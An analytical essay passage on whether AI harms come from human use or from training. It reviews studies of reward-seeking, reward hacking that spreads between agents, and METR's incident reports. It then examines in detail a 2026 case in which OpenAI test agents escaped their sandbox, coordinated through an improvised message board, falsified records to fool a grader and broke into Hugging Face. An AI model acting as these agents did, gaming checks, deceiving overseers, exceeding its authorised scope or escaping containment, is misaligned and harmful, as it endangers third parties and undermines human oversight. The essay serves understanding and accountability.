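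Comparing models on the same tasks is a crude way to vary the training while keeping the request fixed. GPT-5.4 cheated roughly one and a half times as often as Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that requests alone don't explain the cheating. The difference is modest, and the models also differ in ability, which may affect how often they need to cheat to get a result. But AISI's researchers found no link between capability and cheating in these tests, and CyberScoop reports that they blame the way developers train the models.

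### Teaching models what the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came much closer to changing only the reward. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. During training, an automatic process called the *grader* scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader.

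They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred a certain harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If *R* is the share of programs written in the style, the measure is

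*R*(grader likes it, users don't) − *R*(users like it, grader doesn't).

A model that ignored both would score about zero, and one that always sided with the grader would score 1. The researchers actually compared log-odds instead of plain shares, because a share near zero or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers had to set the grader's preferences against someone else's because models tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. In early trials, a model that learned only what European law required concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preferences in the instructions, since a model might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified whom each model was pleasing in nearly every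 comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew as training went on. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

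A second experiment used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
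| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. Another test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In one run the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out, so it had evidently registered the promise. The researchers chose that example because it was vivid, but the figures in the table do not depend on it.

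The task was the same in both columns, and the late model's behaviour followed the reward, or at least what the model believed about it. Of all the experiments, this one best matches the other view's prediction that what a system pursues will change with the reward even when the request stays the same. The researchers tested several other explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. The comparisons that left out the grader also count against better absorption, which should have enlarged those differences too.

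People who used o3 never used these versions, because OpenAI gives its models further training before release. Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly published model with saved versions from before and after such training, and found no effect. This was one person's project during a course, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalising from a single company's training run.

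### How training could produce this without anyone wanting it

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, distinguishes reward hacking, which is a form of cheating, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would score well and acting on it. A system can reward-hack without any concept of a score, as one early program did when it learned to steer a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly because it expects the grader to catch any cheating, and it may stop behaving well if it thinks nobody is checking.

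Training can spread a habit that no developer asked for, as a small calculation shows. Suppose developers choose only a task and an automatic check, and the model starts out cheating in 1% of its attempts. Cheating passes the check 90% of the time and honest work 60%, so cheating scores 0.3 more on average. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.3), or about 1.35. After 16 rounds the model cheats more than half the time, and after 30 rounds about 99% of the time.

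Suppose instead that the developers spread the 30 rounds over 30 kinds of task, each with a different loophole. Training now encourages each trick in only one round, so each stays rare, at about 1.3%. But a habit of asking what the grader will check could help with all 30 tasks. If it helps as much on each task as cheating did in the first example, training encourages it in every round and it grows from 1% to about 99%. Real training is far messier, but the example shows why varied tasks can favour reward-seeking over particular tricks.

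Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a general framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar result with a toy mathematical model, in which the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to take over.

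If this is right, the standard remedy of adding more varied tests may not work. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital took them. Its developers could expose that mistake with X-rays from more hospitals. A model that is good at working out what each grader rewards would pass the extra tests too, so training would not penalise the habit.

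Developers' instructions during training can still change what a model learns. Rogero describes Anthropic experiments in which models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the company told models during training that cheating was allowed, this other misbehaviour was much less common. The models still got rewards for cheating, but they were no longer disobeying anyone when they did it. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and the method has known gaps. The experiments show that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, and that people outside the conversation can influence how a model behaves before any user types a request.

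### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also change without any new training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code specially to pass the test.

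Agents running a model called gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents got this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 without it. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

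Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it works as permission, by showing what the group tolerates, or simply because it gives them a method they had not thought of. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. So permission matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw the results still cheated.

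Warnings from honest agents could reduce cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But 82% cheated despite a warning when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

The models' weights and the ban stayed the same throughout, so the change in behaviour came from what the agents read. A defender of the extension view could compare this with the shutdown tests. The instructions forbade cheating but also stated that passing code would be accepted, and some agents may have taken the second statement as the real rule. This is a fair account of the first experiments. It explains less well why agents copied a cheat that they knew a reviewer had rejected, since by then the team had both forbidden cheating and refused to accept it.

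Training evidently matters too, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another group found the opposite with earlier models, where an Anthropic model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in a real company.

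The spread also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Elsewhere, agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%). The effect almost vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This pattern looks more like following a local example than acquiring a lasting goal.

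### METR's 44 incidents

The best evidence against the role-play objection comes from agents that misbehaved when nobody was trying to make them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. It also collected incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, excluding any from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

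METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. METR came across 18 while measuring what models could do. Another 24 come from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scored each incident for deception and for *overreach*, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found elements of both in 25 incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled the systems monitoring it or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

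METR picked the incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, so the list can't show how common such behaviour is. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each one's severity, often from a short public description. METR's other figures give a better idea of frequency. On its longest tasks, at least 16% of the runs that seemed to succeed involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce checked real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened checks on their work. It rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

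METR collected incidents without varying the conditions, so its list can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the reward. But METR included only steps that clearly went against what the user wanted, so the users' requests don't explain them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to look as if they had. One would expect this from training that rewards finished work, and it fits the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did anything egregious to gain long-term power, and it says it gave little weight to staged demonstrations such as the blackmail study.

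METR also judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. The companies took part voluntarily. Each could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and could ask for details to be removed. METR therefore can't rule out much more serious incidents that companies did not report or never noticed.

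## The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

An incident more serious than any on METR's list became public in July 2026. During a test of hacking skill at OpenAI, AI agents escaped the closed environment they were supposed to work in. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Some commentators saw this as proof that AI can act against people without anyone asking it to, while others thought OpenAI had misused its own tool.

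Two detailed accounts appeared in late August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### From a hacking test to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a short piece of hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment without direct access to the internet or to other agents. To measure the most a model can do, the company switches off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

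Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of them, the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents had been finding ways to communicate since May. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, so it used a shared store of software packages to leave a note asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board.

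| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes, and some reach the internet without permission |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the package store; an alert goes off, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | The store breaks down under the agents' activity; OpenAI replaces it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task asks other agents for help, and a new message board forms |
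| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12–13 July | The agents gain wider access, most of them stop running, and Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack, and it tells the public |

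OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

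The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. They also copied some private data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

### What the agents were after

Stealing an answer key, which early reports assumed was the agents' goal, was only part of it. The agents already had a better way to get answers. Within four hours of the first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

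The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check *how* they had got the flags, so they didn't just hand them in. (Here, saying that an agent "concluded" or "believed" something means only that it wrote this in its reasoning and acted accordingly.) An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned" because it expected the grader to disqualify it. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, find out how the grader worked, and falsify the records of what they had done.

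Hugging Face attracted the agents because it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests, which could show how the grader judged them. Some agents guessed that part of the test ran on Hugging Face's machines. METR had an AI model look for motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
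|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Login details and systems that agents could share | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they were supposed to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed mainly interested in the grader and about 30% in solutions or records, though the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

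The attack couldn't have helped the agents much. OpenAI had never set up the check they feared, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

### A tool that its owner misused

Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, accepts that nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face. But he compares a language model to a pinball machine for words, whose engineers have to know how its levers affect each other. He says OpenAI turned off the model's safety mechanisms, gave it tasks with no answer and no way to quit, left a route to the internet open, and didn't monitor what happened. He also thinks "1,200 agents" is a misleading phrase for one model run 1,200 times.

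In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that an agent runs on a loop of prompts and commands. He says a company that lets this loop repeat thousands of times without supervision will almost certainly get a garbled version of what it wanted. He blames the companies that insist on connecting such loops to powerful tools, and suggests that having a person work interactively with a model trained in hacking would be a much safer way to improve security.

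The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to descriptions of the agents as excited, desperate or willing to die for each other. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints Seth's argument that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope." Seth worries that talk of feelings distracts people from how poorly the tests were isolated.

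Much of this is right. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, and most of the agents were copies of one model. They had different tasks and amounts of time, but agreement among 700 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 700 independent judges. But the copies divided up the work, and METR thinks they achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run.

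Salvaggio exaggerates when he says that OpenAI turned off *all* the safety mechanisms. The company ran the tests without its hacking filters, its usual instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But neither of the tested models was a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests and not to refuse. The tests also ran in a sandbox, which is a safety mechanism, although the agents got out of it.

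Some OpenAI staff did notice what the agents were doing, so it is also wrong to say that nobody was watching, but the response reflects poorly on the company. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After the alert on 27 June, investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw the message board, but let the test continue. After the breakdown in July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and started again within days. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Nobody stepped in during the attack, and the company learned of its agents' part in it a week after it ended. Before these details came out, researchers told Scientific American that they suspected poor isolation and monitoring.

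Newport first described the groups of agents as a way of managing prompts, in which one loop hands parts of its job to others. After readers pointed out that these agents were working on separate tasks and had found each other, he corrected this part of his account in a note on 1 September, accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) still said in October that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, but it had not provided that tool in these tests and meant to keep the agents apart.

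Seth may well be right that the agents felt nothing. His comparison with water is less helpful, because the agents' actions depended on what they had read about the grader, while water would take the same course whatever anyone had written about the valley. One of Newport's readers similarly argued that the agents would probably not have done many of the things they did if they had not expected the grader to check their methods. OpenAI could test that prediction, without settling whether the agents have feelings, by telling agents that only the flag counts.

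### A limit of general intelligence

Archer and Suhendra regard language models as "plot extenders". They think OpenAI's models could not step back and question a plan that kept failing, so in their view the attack showed the "boundaries of AI's generality" rather than a rogue AI.

The agents' behaviour fits this surprisingly well at one point. Many of them concluded that their task was impossible. The sensible response was to report that and stop, but they treated the impossibility as another obstacle. A person who found that an exam question had no answer might tell the examiner, and would be unlikely to break into another university to find out how the question was marked.

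But some of the agents asked in their reasoning whether what they were doing was ethical or within their task, and a few changed course. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, so its failure to stop may reflect what the company rewarded more than a limit on what such a model can understand. Better instructions should make little difference if the models lacked the ability to step back, but they might change a habit learned in training. OpenAI's later experiments, described below, favour the second explanation. Archer could reply that obeying a better instruction isn't the same as questioning a bad plan. That is true, but obeying the instruction would have been enough to protect Hugging Face.

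### Misalignment as people had predicted it

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the opposite reading within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He lists several points in OpenAI's favour, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that the company had turned off some safeguards. He also grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but replies that this is "how misalignment was always going to work".

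Alexander has in mind a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. That AI is also following its instruction. Critics used to object that language models have no such goals, because they only predict the next word and so imitate people. Alexander recalls the counterargument in the forecast *AI 2027* that companies would later train models to complete long tasks, which would give the models goals based on success. He considers the attack a textbook example of this.

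Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the intrusion the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. In the espionage that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the model did most of the work, but people picked the targets. In the OpenAI case, no person picked Hugging Face, and learning about a grader would be an unlikely motive for a person to attack it.

Alexander wrote before either investigation, and some of his guesses were wrong. According to METR, OpenAI made clear in its instructions that an agent should use only the specified flaw, and warned that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. Alexander had assumed that the instructions didn't rule out stealing the answers. These instructions make it harder to describe the case as an AI doing what it was told. They presumably did not mention other companies' servers, but an agent could infer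 without a separate ban that those were out of bounds, and many did.

Alexander also asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way in. METR found a related case, in which one agent suggested to the others that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. This shows some restraint, although the agents were using a computer they had already broken into, and the one that objected probably went on to take part in the attack.

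### Did the agents know the limits?

METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." METR found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

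Newport warns against relying on such passages. Studies have shown that a model's written reasoning sometimes has little to do with how it reached its answer. Models are also trained on much science fiction about AI turning on people, and may reproduce it when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. He thinks it borders on malpractice to publish selected quotations as evidence of malicious intent.

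This is a fair warning about the quotations, and METR checked only 10 to 30 records on this question. But the agents' actions support the same conclusion. They tried to hide how they had obtained their flags because they expected the grader to enforce the rule about the intended flaw. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contain false entries that agents deliberately created, although these all seem to have been small experiments and were easy to spot. If an agent disguises an act because a rule forbids it, the rule is affecting its behaviour. Under the counterfactual test, that is a sign that the agent has registered the limit, whether its written reasoning is sincere or copied from a novel.

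Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. METR describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided on ethical grounds not to do so, but it kept working with stolen login details. A search of the whole collection of records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. One of the agents wondered whether to notify someone about a serious security breach, but concluded that there was no user to tell.

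The agents, however, reasoned constantly about getting past automatic checks and only rarely about deceiving humans, so it would be wrong to picture them as plotting against people. In the clearest examples of deception METR found, agents described harmful changes to Hugging Face's files in innocent-sounding terms. Hundreds of agents trying to satisfy an imaginary grader can do a lot of damage without wanting to harm or control anyone.

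Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. To learn how the grader worked, the agents needed one of them to finish early and send back information, or to run an experiment that might crash its own task. Agents with little time left often volunteered, and others gave in to pressure. One with plenty of time left agreed to end its run, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents like this one mostly thought they had little to lose because the grader would fail them anyway. But no user had asked an agent to abandon its task so that others could cheat, and doing so would not have improved its own score. METR mentioned one researcher's suggestion that the models learned this from being trained to collaborate, but did not investigate it.

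### Instructions and training

Both investigations took place after the attack, so neither could rerun it with one condition changed. OpenAI came closest to such a test with a new evaluation that measures how often models break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models. The product instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

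This is the best evidence in the case for the extension view. It suggests that the operator's choices made a large difference and that the models could stay within limits when told to. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which change worked. The company calls the experiments preliminary, and they may have used a different model, because it had locked away the internal one after the incident. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave about seven attackers out of 700.

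Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI searched records of earlier training runs and found that models had received rewards for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a simulated social network, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The automatic check passed the result, and training made such behaviour more likely.

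This kind of probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the main model. In rare cases, agents also learned to communicate through channels nobody had given them. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. One would expect this pattern if varied tasks favour a general habit of looking for loopholes over any single trick.

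A rise during training is weaker evidence than a comparison between two copies of a model with different rewards, because the model also became more capable as it trained, and a more capable model may find more ways round an obstacle. But OpenAI's own explanation is that rewards reinforced the behaviour, and it had no obvious reason to invent a cause that reflects badly on its training. Together with the experiments on instructions, this suggests that the attack had at least two causes: a tendency the models had learned and a setting that did little to restrain it.

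### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could study, and almost all of their evidence comes from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the events in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Higgins is right that this leaves out some of the most important questions. OpenAI answers several of them in its report, but METR did not check the report's claims.

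Even within those limits, METR had far too much to read. It estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board, and the records often ran to millions of words or parts of words. It therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent hid a harmful change behind an innocent description, the model's summary didn't say that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by the model but isn't confident that it would have caught them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends heavily on the model's reading, so it is less certain than the counts of agents and messages.

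The investigators could not question the internal model or run new tests on it. They also do not know why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Something outside the agents probably ended their runs, so nobody knows how much further they would have gone.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing from OpenAI for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, and METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR also admits that, when drafting and editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Official inquiries may reveal more. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that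 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened investigations by early November.

### Where the use ended

OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so the narrow and wide senses of "use" are harder to separate here than for a customer with a chatbot. As the operator, OpenAI ran the tests without filters, gave agents days to work on impossible tasks and restarted after two alerts. Part of the danger therefore lay in use even in the narrow sense, and different decisions by the people running the tests might well have prevented the attack.

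The narrow claim, however, is that the dangers lie *only* in human use. The operator asked the agents to solve hacking puzzles by a stated method and on assigned programs. It did not ask them to attack another company, and the agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. What they had learned in training also seems to have contributed, and training is not part of running a test. A customer who rented the same model and gave it the same puzzles could have had the same trouble, with no say in how OpenAI trained it.

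Comparing the two models might show how much depended on training. They took the same test, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about one in twenty of the attackers. But OpenAI withheld some of the figures on how many agents it launched, so it isn't clear whether Sol was less likely to join or had fewer agents running.

In the wide sense, everything that happened resulted from what people did with AI. OpenAI's staff built the models, rewarded the wrong behaviour, set up the sandbox and chose to continue. The company can change all of these things, so the wide claim is a good guide to prevention. It is also compatible with saying that AI did something to people, because the people at Hugging Face weren't using OpenAI's agents. They found an intruder in their systems and shut it out before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were there.

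## Who answers for the harm

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to make up for its agents' attack. He requested computing power worth $100 million to help Hugging Face's users build defences, and said the two companies were having "good conversations", according to Novak's *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (2026). Several writers on technology nevertheless feared that OpenAI would escape blame if people believed the agents had acted by themselves. The same fear underlies the moral argument that we should adopt the extension view, and regard AI as a tool, because calling it autonomous gives the people who build and run it an excuse.

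### The Trojan horse

Schlienger compares the idea of autonomous AI to a Trojan horse, because people who think they are dealing with an independent machine are dealing with a proxy for somebody whose intentions may be unclear. The idea is convenient for whoever controls the machine, and he calls it "a cop-out from collective responsibility".

The comparison to the wooden horse fits deliberate harm better than carelessness. The Greeks inside the horse knew what they were going to do, and a landlord who fixes prices through a program and then blames the algorithm is in much the same position. But Schlienger also attributes AI's harms to sloppy thinking, and a sloppy engineer has no secret plan. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the intrusion, so talk of autonomy could have hidden carelessness but not a plan.

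In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio explain how such an excuse can arise without anyone planning it. They trace it to two mistakes, one of which is a confusion about the word "autonomy". Researchers call a program autonomous if it decides what to do while it is running, based on the conditions it meets, without asking a person. Suppose a trading program has to choose between two equally good companies. It might ask its owner, or it might pick the first in alphabetical order. Picking alphabetically makes the program more autonomous in the researchers' sense, but it doesn't give it any more free will. People outside the field hear the word and imagine a machine with interests of its own.

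The other mistake, which Johnson and Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness", is to forget the people who decide what to build, what equipment to connect it to, where to use it and who will watch it. They propose that "AI system" should mean the program together with these people and their institutions. A military drone, for example, may select targets by itself, but officers decide when to launch it, and a strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

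Johnson and Verdicchio's distinction doesn't require people to have planned everything a machine does. They define AI research as designing programs that can reach a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action. But they also argue that fear of uncontrollable AI is misdirected, since code and hardware limit what a machine can do. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner won't fly, and Microsoft's Twitter bot, which learned racial slurs from users, didn't learn to get into their bank accounts. They criticise the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for imagining a chess robot that breaks into computers to get more resources for chess, because someone would have to give the robot the means to break in.

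That was a fair description of the machines in use in 2017. AI agents can now do much more, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to learn about a grader, although nobody had told them to. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that people let the agents run commands and left them a route to the internet. That is true, and it is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it no longer provides much reassurance about what such a system might do.

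### The dispute over "AI civilizations"

At the end of August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports on the intrusion as the history of three successive AI "civilizations". The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that neither report uses that word. Patel named two of the leading agents Philip and Alexander, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026).

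The economist Christian Catalini replied on X that such language is dangerous "because it points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution". He argued that AI companies are in a race, and that anything that delays better models, including security, works against their strongest incentive. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) also quotes him as blaming training, since the agents were solving the kind of problem their developers had repeatedly trained them on. Anil Seth added that people might conclude from Patel's language that AI is conscious and deserves legal rights.

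The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* describes the dispute as a battle over words that can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, considers talk of autonomy a "convenient framing" for OpenAI. She says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that it lets the company absolve itself while making its models look extremely powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks OpenAI encouraged Patel's version by reporting on the incident as though the models were the main actors.

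In an addendum, Patel defended using words like "motivation" and "collaboration" for behaviour that, in his view, nobody could make sense of without them. Goedecke (2026) argues similarly in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as roughly like people helps predict what they will do. Someone who does so will expect some agents to lead, some to give in to persuasion and some to refuse, while someone who regards them as steel balls bouncing round a machine needs a new explanation for each behaviour. Goedecke compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which can be useful although a company has no feelings.

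Goedecke's argument supports ordinary words such as "plan" and "persuade" better than it supports "civilization". Once a reader knows that the agents shared messages and divided up the work, calling them a civilization doesn't help the reader predict anything more. It may even mislead by suggesting a lasting society, when there were only some weeks of activity, mostly by copies of one model.

There is little sign that the language helped OpenAI escape blame. Patel's essay did not prevent the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general from investigating. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that attention should stay on the company's accountability, but defends human comparisons because they help non-experts understand the attack. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*,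 Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the intrusion "GPT's first felony", which attributes the crime to the model. But Soares also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he is very unlikely to think that the people who build AI are innocent. These examples come from people who follow AI closely, and the wording might affect other people more.

### A convenient belief can still be true

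Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, answered the argument from blame a month before Patel's essay. A Bluesky user had told him that the only intent in such an attack comes from the prompt that starts it. In *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton writes that he too had at first avoided human terms for AI, because attributing intentions to models could absolve the people who build them. But he came to think that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even though the models are "not fully under the control of their makers". In a later column, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, he calls the attack "autonomous" and still holds the company to account.

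Newton's position is familiar in law. Under England's Animals Act 1971, anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does even if they were careful, with a few exceptions. A zoo can't avoid liability by arguing that the tiger acted on its own. Legislators are strict about tigers because a tiger may do things its keeper doesn't want. Similarly, a company has more reason to contain its agents if it believes they might do something nobody asked for. Calling the agents autonomous would excuse OpenAI only if it could not have known the risk, but its staff had seen agents getting onto the internet in May.

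Talk of AI autonomy could be true even if it did help companies avoid blame. The owners of a collapsed mine would probably prefer the cause to have been an earthquake, so investigators should check the seismograph records instead of taking the owners' word for it. But earthquakes do sometimes bring down mines. Similarly, the argument from blame is a good reason to distrust what an AI company says about its own models, especially when only the company has the records, but it isn't evidence of what the models did.

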